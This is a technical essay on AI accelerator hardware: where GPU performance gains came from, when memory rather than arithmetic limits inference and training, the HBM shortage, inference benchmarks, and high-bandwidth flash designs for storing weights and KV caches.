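People who propose a new kind of chip usually report a large speedup over existing ones. Three earlier changes can serve as a reference class for judging these figures.

GPUs began as graphics chips. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, used them to cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day, perhaps a twentyfold speedup. For sparse coding, another method, they reported a speedup of 5 to 16 times over earlier methods, but part of that came from a new parallel algorithm.

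Three years later AlexNet, a network trained on two NVIDIA GPUs, won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. In a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described it as the start of the modern AI boom. GPUs were not yet the obvious choice, and around the same time another team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. NVIDIA did not add hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which suits neural networks, until 2016.

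Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered service in 2015, was more specialised and could run trained networks but not train them. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it was 15 to 30 times as fast as a server CPU or GPU of the same period. The GPU, NVIDIA's K80, used a design introduced in 2012 and had no matrix units. NVIDIA introduced its own matrix units in 2017, so the TPU's advantage over the best available GPU soon narrowed.

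Google used TPUs itself and rented them out through its cloud service, but only recently began selling them directly to other companies. By the third quarter of 2026, its partner Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The TPU took about a decade to reach that scale, even with the backing of Google, one of the world's largest buyers of computers.

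Matrix units spread faster because they came inside GPUs that laboratories already bought and knew how to program. NVIDIA calls its version Tensor Cores. Each of the first ones, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix in a single clock cycle. They helped raise peak speed about sixfold, from 21 trillion operations per second in the previous chip to 125 trillion. AMD added similar units in 2020 and Intel in 2022.

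Lower-precision numbers came to market in the same way, with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in the H100 generation (called Hopper) and 4-bit arithmetic in Blackwell. A Blackwell GPU's rated speed at 4 bits is five times an H100's at 8 bits. In a benchmark that trained Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA reported that Blackwell GPUs at 4 bits were up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs at 8 bits. The number format accounts for only part of this gain, because each Blackwell GPU contains two large dies and each Hopper GPU contains one.

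### Where NVIDIA's thousandfold gain came from

The peak speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose from about 4 trillion operations per second with the K20X of 2012 to about 4,000 trillion with the H100. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) attributed this thousandfold gain to four sources. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to Blackwell, which raised the total gain to about 5,000-fold.

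| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell | Share of gain to H100, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 10% |
| Two dies per GPU | – | 2× | – |

Smaller number formats helped most because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, and binary circuits work the same way. Going from 32 bits to 16 therefore cuts the energy by a factor of four, and going from 16 to 8 cuts it by another factor of four.

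Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more operations. In the older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, fetching and decoding one instruction, and fetching its inputs, takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A multiplication and an addition together take only 1.5 picojoules, so with the overhead the two operations use 31.5 picojoules, or about 16 each. A matrix instruction performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same 30 of overhead, or about 1.1 picojoules each. Energy per operation therefore falls by a factor of about 14, close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

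The manufacturing process contributed surprisingly little. Dally points out that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than threefold between the K20X and Blackwell. That spacing matters more than the name of the process, which went from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre" and suggests a sevenfold reduction in size.

Sparsity means many of the numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them. NVIDIA's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. Developers must set the smallest weights to zero to fit this pattern, then retrain the model to recover its accuracy.

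Few users would have seen the full thousandfold gain. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only with 8-bit numbers and sparse weights. At 16 bits without sparsity, its peak is about 1,000 trillion, roughly 250 times that of the K20X. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing precisions in such comparisons, and calculate that it nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

How much of the gain is credited to each source also depends on the method of counting. The Next Platform credited architecture with a factor of 100 and precision with only 4, because the numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8. Dally's factor of 16 for precision reflects the energy of multiplication, which is a better guide to how much arithmetic a chip can do within a power limit.

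Dally's figures also seem to give chips a much larger role than Epoch AI's do. In the Singapore talk, he compared the 5,000-fold gain per chip with a 10-million-fold increase in training compute between 2012 and 2024. On a log scale, chips account for 53% of that growth. But the 5,000-fold figure includes 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips, which had barely begun to ship by the end of 2024. If the 250-fold gain at 16 bits is used instead, the share falls to 34%, close to Epoch AI's estimates.

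### What remains after 4 bits

Smaller number formats, the largest past source of gains, can provide few further gains. Only two more halvings separate 4 bits from 1. NVIDIA's 4-bit format already requires extra steps to stay accurate. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average, and the software clips rare large values to represent the common small ones more precisely. Dally says that choosing the clipping point well makes 4 bits almost as good as 6.

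Dally expects number formats to go well below 4 bits. Asked whether progress could continue at the same pace, he conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" but saw room for several more doublings in performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that bit widths can keep shrinking. Dally knows what NVIDIA is developing and has an interest in sounding confident, but even on his view, smaller formats will stop yielding gains after a few more reductions.

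Complex instructions offer even less room for improvement. Dally puts the instruction overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing it entirely would save around a tenth of the energy. Better manufacturing brought a threefold gain in twelve years, or less than 10% a year, and Dally expects diminishing returns from it. Sparsity has more potential, because today's GPUs exploit zeros only in the weights, and only for up to half of the weights. Dally wants to use zeros in the activations as well, and to remove a larger share of the weights.

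Moving data and using the on-chip memories accounted for 53% of the energy used by an experimental chip that NVIDIA built for neural networks, according to Dally. Arithmetic accounted for the other 47%, so even if it had used no energy, the total would have fallen by less than half. Smaller number formats increase the share that goes to moving data, because halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter but the energy of moving a number only to a half.

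Memory-centric designs aim to reduce the energy used to move data, which depends mostly on how far the data travels. In the same older process, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50 picojoules, including 45 to carry the address there and the data back. Reading it from DRAM takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes less than 4.

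In 2024 Dally estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together make hardware another 10 times as efficient. One of NVIDIA's small test chips reaches 95.6 TOPS/W, compared with about 9 for the H100. This comparison only partly supports the estimate, because the test chip used 4-bit numbers, half its inputs were zeros, and it ran at its lowest operating voltage, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers in a complete commercial GPU.

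### The hardware lottery

The chips that exist influence which models researchers develop. Hooker, the critic of scaling, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By Dally's account, the algorithms behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s and large enough image collections from the late 2000s, but researchers still needed a fast enough chip.

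Sparsity is a smaller example. Around 2015, Dally and Song Han showed that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. But the remaining connections formed an irregular pattern that hardware handles poorly, and Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a way to exploit the sparsity. NVIDIA settled on the rule of two zeros in every four weights because it keeps the calculation regular. A network with far more zeros gains nothing from this hardware if they don't follow that pattern.

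When an audience member in Singapore asked Dally about the lottery, he called it "a very good thing". Researchers judge algorithms by how well they run on GPUs, so they develop algorithms that run well on GPUs and then buy more GPUs. Dally replied "Why would we want to?" when asked whether anyone could break the cycle.

Model design also influences chip design. Dally argues against specialising GPUs too narrowly, citing DeepSeek V3, whose mixture of experts and new form of attention would have run badly on a chip hardwired for older models.

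Software gives NVIDIA a further advantage. In the six months after the H100's first benchmark results, NVIDIA's programmers made the same chip 2.5 to 3 times as fast by tuning the code. A rival chip with hardware twice as good could therefore still be slower than a GPU with more mature software. AMD's best GPU of 2025 had a 12% higher peak speed than NVIDIA's at 16 bits, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge such margins too small to threaten NVIDIA's dominance, partly because its software is more efficient and more widely supported.

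The lottery also makes new hardware hard to judge, because tests on today's models may underrate a chip that would suit other kinds of model better. But people could use the same argument to excuse almost any disappointing result. It is convincing only once someone has trained such a model and shown that it matches a Transformer of similar cost.

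## When does memory limit a model more than arithmetic?

Memory limits a model's speed when the chip performs so few operations on each byte it reads that its arithmetic units have to wait for data. This is normal in decode, particularly with long texts. Prefill and most training avoid this limit because each read of the weights serves thousands of tokens. In very large training runs, the network between chips is more likely to be the limit. Memory has also become the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in 2026 manufacturers could not make enough of it.

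### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate which limit applies:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The program's attainable speed rises in proportion to its intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, at an intensity equal to peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H100 performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits and reads 3.35 TB/s from its memory, so a program needs about 600 FLOP per byte to reach the chip's peak. A program that does only 60 FLOP per byte can reach at most a tenth of that speed.

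Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It applies the model to time, counting only the longer of the arithmetic and the data transfers. This simplification is reasonable because one usually takes much longer than the other. When the two times are close, the chip can do both at once, loading the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

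### Decode with a 70-billion-parameter model

A rack of 72 GB200 chips, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, performs 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 4 bits and reads 576 TB/s. Each chip therefore performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 4 bits, or half that at 8 bits, and reads 8 TB/s. A dense model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits has 70 GB of weights, which fit on one such chip. For a single request, each decode step takes:

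reading the weights: 70 GB / 8 TB/s = 8.75 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ FLOP / (5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.028 milliseconds

The chip produces one token every 8.75 milliseconds, or about 114 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are busy only 0.3% of the time. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would make no noticeable difference to its speed, but doubling its memory bandwidth would double it.

Because a batch shares one reading of the weights, the two times become equal at a batch size of

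(peak FLOP/s × bytes per weight) / (2 × bandwidth) = (5 × 10¹⁵ × 1) / (2 × 8 × 10¹²) ≈ 313

At that point the chip produces almost 36,000 tokens a second, and each user still gets 114. More requests slow everyone down without raising the total. The threshold for the H100 is nearly the same, about 300. Using 4-bit weights and 4-bit arithmetic doesn't change the threshold either, because the time spent reading weights and the time spent on arithmetic both halve.

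### What the KV cache changes

This calculation leaves out the KV caches, which are separate for each request in a batch. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 325 GB of cache for a million tokens, or 0.325 MB per token, so a request with 8,000 tokens of context adds 2.6 GB to what the chip must read at every step. The table adds these caches to the example but ignores the arithmetic of attention, which is small for this model at this context length.

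| Batch size | Reading weights | Reading KV caches | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.03 ms | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 8.75 ms | 3.3 ms | 0.3 ms | 83 | 830 |
| 44 | 8.75 ms | 14.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 43 | 1,900 |

The table stops at 44 because that fills the chip's 186 GB of memory. At that point, arithmetic takes about 5% of the time, and the chip has far too little memory to reach the threshold of 313.

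More memory capacity alone would not make arithmetic the limit. Each additional request adds 0.028 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the chip can read 224 MB in that time. If each request's cache is larger than that, reading it takes longer than the arithmetic, so reading remains the limit at any batch size. For this model, a 224 MB cache holds about 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words of English.

Newer models reduce the problem with smaller caches. Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2, stores a compressed summary of the keys and values and needs about 0.03 MB per token at 8 bits. Working with the compressed form takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic, but this is usually worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth still limits this model's decode at every batch size when requests have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

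A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but a large batch uses nearly all of them, so the chips must read almost the whole model at each step. For Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, a GB200 rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all 500 GB of weights, and 0.00009 milliseconds to do one token's arithmetic with the 32 billion active parameters. If we ignore caches and attention, reading and arithmetic would take equal time at a batch of nearly 9,800. That is about 31 times the threshold for a dense model, because the model has about 31 times as many total parameters as active ones. Below about 100 requests, the disadvantage relative to a dense model is smaller because the batch doesn't use every expert.

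### How operators use the idle arithmetic

While decode waits for data from memory, a server can work on the prefill of other requests. This technique, called chunked prefill, makes the total time depend on the two phases' combined arithmetic and combined data transfers. Epoch AI calculated that with this technique, arithmetic becomes the limit for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack at about 870 requests with inputs of 8,000 tokens, and at 130 requests with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

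Long contexts increase both memory reads and arithmetic. In decode there is more cache to read, and in prefill the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, a 40-fold drop for inputs 16 times as long.

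Much of that prefill is avoidable in agentic work, where a model alternates between reasoning and using tools over a long session. Each turn repeats most of the earlier text, and a server that has kept the KV cache doesn't need to process it again. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300 GPUs. When the caches had to stay in HBM, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding shared flash storage for the caches produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a favourable workload, but the mechanism is clear enough. The server didn't have enough memory to keep the caches and had to recompute them, so a measurement of GPU activity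 alone would have suggested that it was short of arithmetic capacity.

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each accepted token saves a full read of the weights. According to Epoch AI, good implementations make decode about three times as fast at a fixed batch size and raise total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. The technique helps only while bandwidth is the limit. It also lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, because each request now requires work on several tokens per step.

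Real systems run slower than these calculations predict. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, in the best fit chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time spent sending data between GPUs, which the model doesn't treat separately. Without these corrections, the model predicted speeds five times too high on average. Engineers still find the roofline useful as a target. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats a gap between the roofline and a measured speed as a sign that the software needs more work.

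### Why prefill and training differ

In prefill, the hardware reads the weights once for the whole input. For the 70-billion-parameter model and an 8,000-token question, the arithmetic takes 8,000 × 0.028 = 224 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 8.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 25 times as long, so it is the limit even for a single user.

Training has the same advantage on a larger scale. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on batches of about 4 million tokens. They estimate that each A100 GPU multiplied a block of weights by 2,048 tokens at a time, far more than the few hundred it needs to stay busy. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because much of it is decode.

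Larger training runs lose this advantage as developers divide the work among more GPUs. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes d³ multiplications but involves only 3d² numbers. Halving the sides of the matrices each GPU handles cuts its arithmetic to an eighth but its data only to a quarter, so it does half as much arithmetic per number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working at 8 bits needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to balance its arithmetic and memory.

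GPUs also have to exchange results. If each GPU processes different text, they must combine their gradients after every batch. If they split a single matrix multiplication, they must combine partial sums after every layer. Links between servers are much slower than the memory inside a GPU, so the network usually becomes the limit first.

### How large can a training run get?

Developers could keep the pieces large by using larger batches, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the estimate it gives of how the weights should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so ten times the compute allows a batch only about 1.5 times as large. The layers of a model must also run one after another.

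Under these assumptions, they found that GPUs start to spend much more time waiting for data when a three-month run on H100-generation hardware exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP. That was about 100 times the largest training run when they wrote, and developers would reach it around the end of 2027 at the growth rate of the time. Faster links between servers, already on sale then, would raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

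Beyond that lies a limit that more GPUs can't remove, because every operation takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. Their simplified model has 100 blocks of layers, each needing two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one after another:

time per batch: 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

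batches in three months: about 2.2 × 10⁹

training tokens, at 4 million per batch: about 8.8 × 10¹⁵

parameters, at 20 tokens each: about 4.4 × 10¹⁴

training compute, by the 6 × N × D rule: about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is close to the limit of about 10³¹ FLOP that they found with their full simulation.

The lower threshold of 10²⁸ is much less certain. In their formula it grows with the square of the training time, so extending a run from three months to nine could raise it ninefold. If critical batch sizes grow faster than they assume, as one published set of experiments suggests, the threshold could rise by as much as three orders of magnitude. NVIDIA has also begun to join 72 GPUs with fast links, instead of the eight in the servers they analysed, which has probably raised the threshold too. These limits would still apply to chips that compute inside their own memory, because data would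 still have to travel between chips.

### Has bandwidth fallen behind?

Ma and Patterson argue that memory bandwidth is falling further behind arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A program therefore had to do nearly five times as much arithmetic per byte fetched from memory to keep the newer chips busy. Arithmetic in the smaller number formats that AI models use sped up even more.

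HBM has improved steadily, but more slowly than the chips beside it. The table shows the highest figures that Ma and Patterson give for each generation.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack | NVIDIA GPU | Stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GiB | – | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GiB | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GiB | A100 | 5 |
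| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GiB | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GiB | B100 (Blackwell) | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GiB | Rubin | 8 |

Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. HBM4 has more bandwidth than HBM3E because it has twice as many connections, though each is rated slightly slower. NVIDIA runs these connections faster than the figures in the table imply, since Rubin's 22 TB/s works out to 2.75 TB/s per stack.

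Memory bandwidth has roughly kept pace with arithmetic speed in recent chips, although Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. From the H100 to Blackwell, 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold, and bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, partly because NVIDIA used eight stacks of memory instead of five. Epoch AI found that the total HBM bandwidth shipped across all the major AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while its May 2026 analysis put the growth in compute at a factor of 3.4 a year. Chip designers have evidently responded to the shortage of bandwidth by buying more memory for each chip.

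That response is expensive. The price of HBM, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks and denser DRAM are harder to manufacture. By the same measures, ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved in price between 2022 and 2025. DRAM density is also improving more slowly. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but quadrupling the capacity of the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten.

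### The HBM shortage

Memory is the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the share of component spending that went to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, though the later figure ranges from 54% to 73% under the most extreme assumptions. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, accounted for only about 13%, so halving their cost would make a chip only 6 or 7% cheaper to make. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

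NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They also used more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins HBM to the processor. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main obstacles to making more AI chips that year. The HBM figure is weak evidence, because few other products use HBM, so AI companies would buy most of it even if it were plentiful. The low share of logic dies is more informative, because AI companies could have outbid phone and computer makers for more of them, but there was almost no HBM left to buy.

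HBM also competes with other memory for factory capacity. It needs three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how AI demand has therefore caused memory shortages in other industries. In November, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported that tight DRAM supplies had sharply raised graphics card prices.

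TrendForce, a market research firm, told investors in Seoul in November 2026 that the price of HBM would rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. The 288 GB in a Rubin GPU would then cost about $8,500 instead of $3,800. Manufacturers are making more HBM4, and Han (2026), in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips*, expected shipments for Rubin to keep rising through the second half of 2026. But the capacity to stack the dies is growing far more slowly than the price. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage and thinks it will last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

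SK Hynix benefits when customers expect shortages, and memory has a long history of booms followed by gluts. Howell mentions the risk of overcapacity later. A technology that reduces the need for HBM would be worth most during the shortage, but the shortage could easily end before a new kind of chip reaches volume production.

### The Inference Performance Index

If memory and networks often limit speed, FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's alternative, the Inference Performance Index. The index models how many tokens a chip can produce on a fixed workload, based on its arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. Scores are relative to NVIDIA's GB300.

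According to the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic workloads, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Each chip has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory, so neither alone explains the 25-fold gain. Much of it probably comes from connecting more chips. The table compares a server of eight H100s with a rack of 72 GB300s for a model with 500 GB of weights.

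| | Eight H100s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Memory left for KV caches, per chip | 17.5 GB | 281 GB |
| Time to read all the weights once | 18.7 ms | 0.87 ms |

Each GB300 has room for 16 times as much cache as each chip in the server, because the weights take up less than 3% of the rack's memory but most of the server's. The rack also reads the weights 21 times as fast. Group size affects capacity in the index even when the silicon is the same. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server.

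Epoch AI then combined the index with its data on chip sales. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Measured in FLOP/s, the growth would have looked little more than half as large.

In May, Epoch AI had expected inference capacity to grow at about the same rate as compute at any context length. That estimate assumed that every chip was already in a 72-chip rack, so it left out the gain from replacing smaller servers. That omission probably explains part of the difference, and it suggests that some of the 4.6-fold growth was a one-time gain. The index also depends on the workload. Short requests in large batches need less memory per unit of arithmetic, so the GB300's advantage on them should be much closer to its advantage in FLOP/s.

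NVIDIA's own results vary just as widely. The company compared a GB300 rack with eight-chip H200 servers on recorded coding sessions from AgentX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It reports that the rack produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many when running Kimi K3. Both comparisons use the same chips, but Kimi K3 is a larger model. Each H200 server has about 1,130 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters (800 GB) fit in one server, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion (1,400 GB) have to be spread across several, with slower links between them.

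FLOP are still the right unit for the total compute of a training run, since the 6 × N × D rule counts the operations needed to train the model. FLOP/s is a less reliable measure of what a stock of chips can do. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that less-optimised workloads may reach only 10–20% of a chip's peak.

No single number of tokens per second can replace it, because the result depends on how long users are willing to wait. In tests of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, five simultaneous requests produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to almost 49,000, but each user got only 32, and the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive for a tenth of the requests. Some newer benchmarks therefore set a minimum speed for each user and count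 how many users the system can serve. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, does this with recorded coding sessions, adding agents until the system can no longer meet the speed targets.

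## What can digital memory-centric designs deliver?

Digital memory-centric designs could probably let operators serve large models with a third to half as many GPUs, and some already generate text several times as fast for a single user. They rarely achieve the tenfold gains that their memory specifications suggest, because easing one bottleneck soon exposes another. Much of the evidence comes from simulations of hardware that is not yet for sale.

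### High-bandwidth flash

Of these designs, high-bandwidth flash (HBF) is the closest to today's chips. It keeps the GPU and its package but replaces or supplements the DRAM stacks with stacks of flash. The flash manufacturer Sandisk proposed it in 2025, and SK hynix later joined the work.

A flash die contains separate sections called planes, and each plane reads one page of about 4 KB at a time. A read takes microseconds, so high bandwidth requires many planes working at once. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, assume 25 planes per die and a read time of 1 microsecond. A stack of 16 dies then delivers:

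16 × 25 × 4,096 bytes / 1 microsecond ≈ 1.6 TB/s

This is similar to an HBM4 stack. The table shows the ballpark comparison that Ma and Patterson give.

| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | Under 80 W | 40 W |
| Read latency | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Bytes per read | 4,096 | 32 |
| Write endurance | Low | High |

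The comparison makes flash look somewhat better than it should, because the best HBM4 stacks reach 2,048 GB/s and 64 GiB. HBF has about eight times their capacity and 20% less bandwidth. Patterson also leads the advisory board that Sandisk (2025) set up for HBF, so he is not a neutral judge.

Estimates of HBF's power use differ widely. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* reports Sandisk's claim that HBF uses nearly the same power as HBM4. *HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) cites a design that assumes 160 W per stack, so six stacks could draw 960 W.

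Bandwidth limits how much of the extra capacity a model can use for each token. If a user will wait 0.1 seconds per token, an HBF stack can deliver 164 GB in that time, about a third of its contents. Son and colleagues estimate that a stack built with existing low-latency flash would reach only 0.35 TB/s, enough to deliver 35 GB, or 7% of its contents, in the same time. In their simulations, GPUs with this slower flash often supported smaller batches than GPUs with HBM4 and left up to 95% of the flash unused.

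### Storing weights in flash

For fixed weights, the main difficulty is latency. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiplying a vector by a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix of 8-bit weights, which takes an H200 GPU about 4 microseconds. If the GPU fetched the weights only when it needed them, waiting for the flash would add another 4 microseconds. HBF designs therefore load the next weights into a small buffer while the GPU works on the current ones.

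Small matrices also waste bandwidth. Matching the H200's memory bandwidth takes about 4,900 planes, but one expert's 12 MB weight matrix fills only 3,072 pages, so reading that matrix alone leaves more than a third of the planes idle. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this waste by spreading the weights across the planes in the order in which the model uses them. In their simulation, adding six HBF stacks to a GPU multiplied its throughput by 2.49 and its energy efficiency by 1.93.

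In a mixture of experts, software can't know far in advance which expert the next token will need. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026), a design from Huawei and ETH Zürich, has the memory controller follow the GPU's requests and fetch the next block just before the current one runs out. In simulation, it was 6.2 times as fast as an earlier HBF design that relied on fixed instructions from the compiler, so speed depends on the controller as well as the flash.

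Compared with GPUs that had only HBM, the design was 2.2 times as fast and needed about a third as many GPU packages to produce a token every 50 milliseconds. But it used only about 9% less energy.

Even weights that never change put wear on flash. Each read slightly disturbs other cells in the same block, so the controller must copy the block elsewhere after 100,000 to 1 million reads and erase the original. The layout that Oliveira and colleagues describe has about 131,000 blocks in a 512 GB stack. If the stack always ran at full bandwidth and spread its reads evenly, the wear would be:

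page reads: 1.6 TB/s / 4,096 bytes ≈ 400 million per second

reads per block: 400 million / 131,000 ≈ 3,000 per second

time between refreshes: 33 seconds to 5.5 minutes

Flash that stores one bit per cell lasts about 100,000 erase cycles, so refreshing alone could use up its rated life in five weeks to a year. This is a worst case, since servers don't read at full speed all day. Wang and colleagues also note that flash can last up to 50 times as long if it doesn't have to retain data for years. Still, designers have to consider endurance even when the data is read-only. Copying a block takes about 55 milliseconds, and *FLINT* adds a spare plane to each die so that copying doesn't delay the GPU.

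### Storing KV caches in flash

Ma and Patterson consider HBF unsuitable for KV caches, which change with every token, but suitable for context that changes slowly, such as a large code base shared across many requests.

Son and colleagues tested a design that keeps both weights and caches in flash. When full-speed HBF replaced all eight HBM stacks on each GPU, eight GPUs could serve batches 1.7 to 5.3 times as large. A single GPU could run models that needed at least four GPUs with HBM4. The advantage shrank as the number of GPUs grew, because the added GPUs gave HBM systems enough memory to form large batches too. With 16 GPUs and long inputs, HBF raised Llama 4 Maverick's throughput by only 4.1% under a strict limit on the time per token, and by 14.8% with no limit.

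They also found that in most cases three years of cache writes would take far more than 100,000 erase cycles. Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's production figures, which imply that each GPU used for decode writes 26.9 TB of cache a day. Over a five-year life, 1 TB of flash can absorb about twice that:

1 TB × 100,000 cycles / 1,826 days ≈ 55 TB per day

The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's figures imply about 65 KB of cache per token, while Llama 3.1 70B needs five times as much. At the same token rate, Llama would write about 134 TB a day, far more than the flash could handle.

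Software can also reduce writes to flash. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, simulated a GPU with eight HBF stacks behind its eight HBM stacks. Recent caches stayed in HBM and older ones moved to flash. The flash lasted 0.99 years when the server took requests in order of arrival, and 13.63 years when it favoured requests whose caches were already on the device and left 10% of the memory free when admitting new ones. With the second policy, the server evicted and rewrote fewer caches and finished the work 14% sooner. These estimates assume one bit per cell and perfectly even wear.

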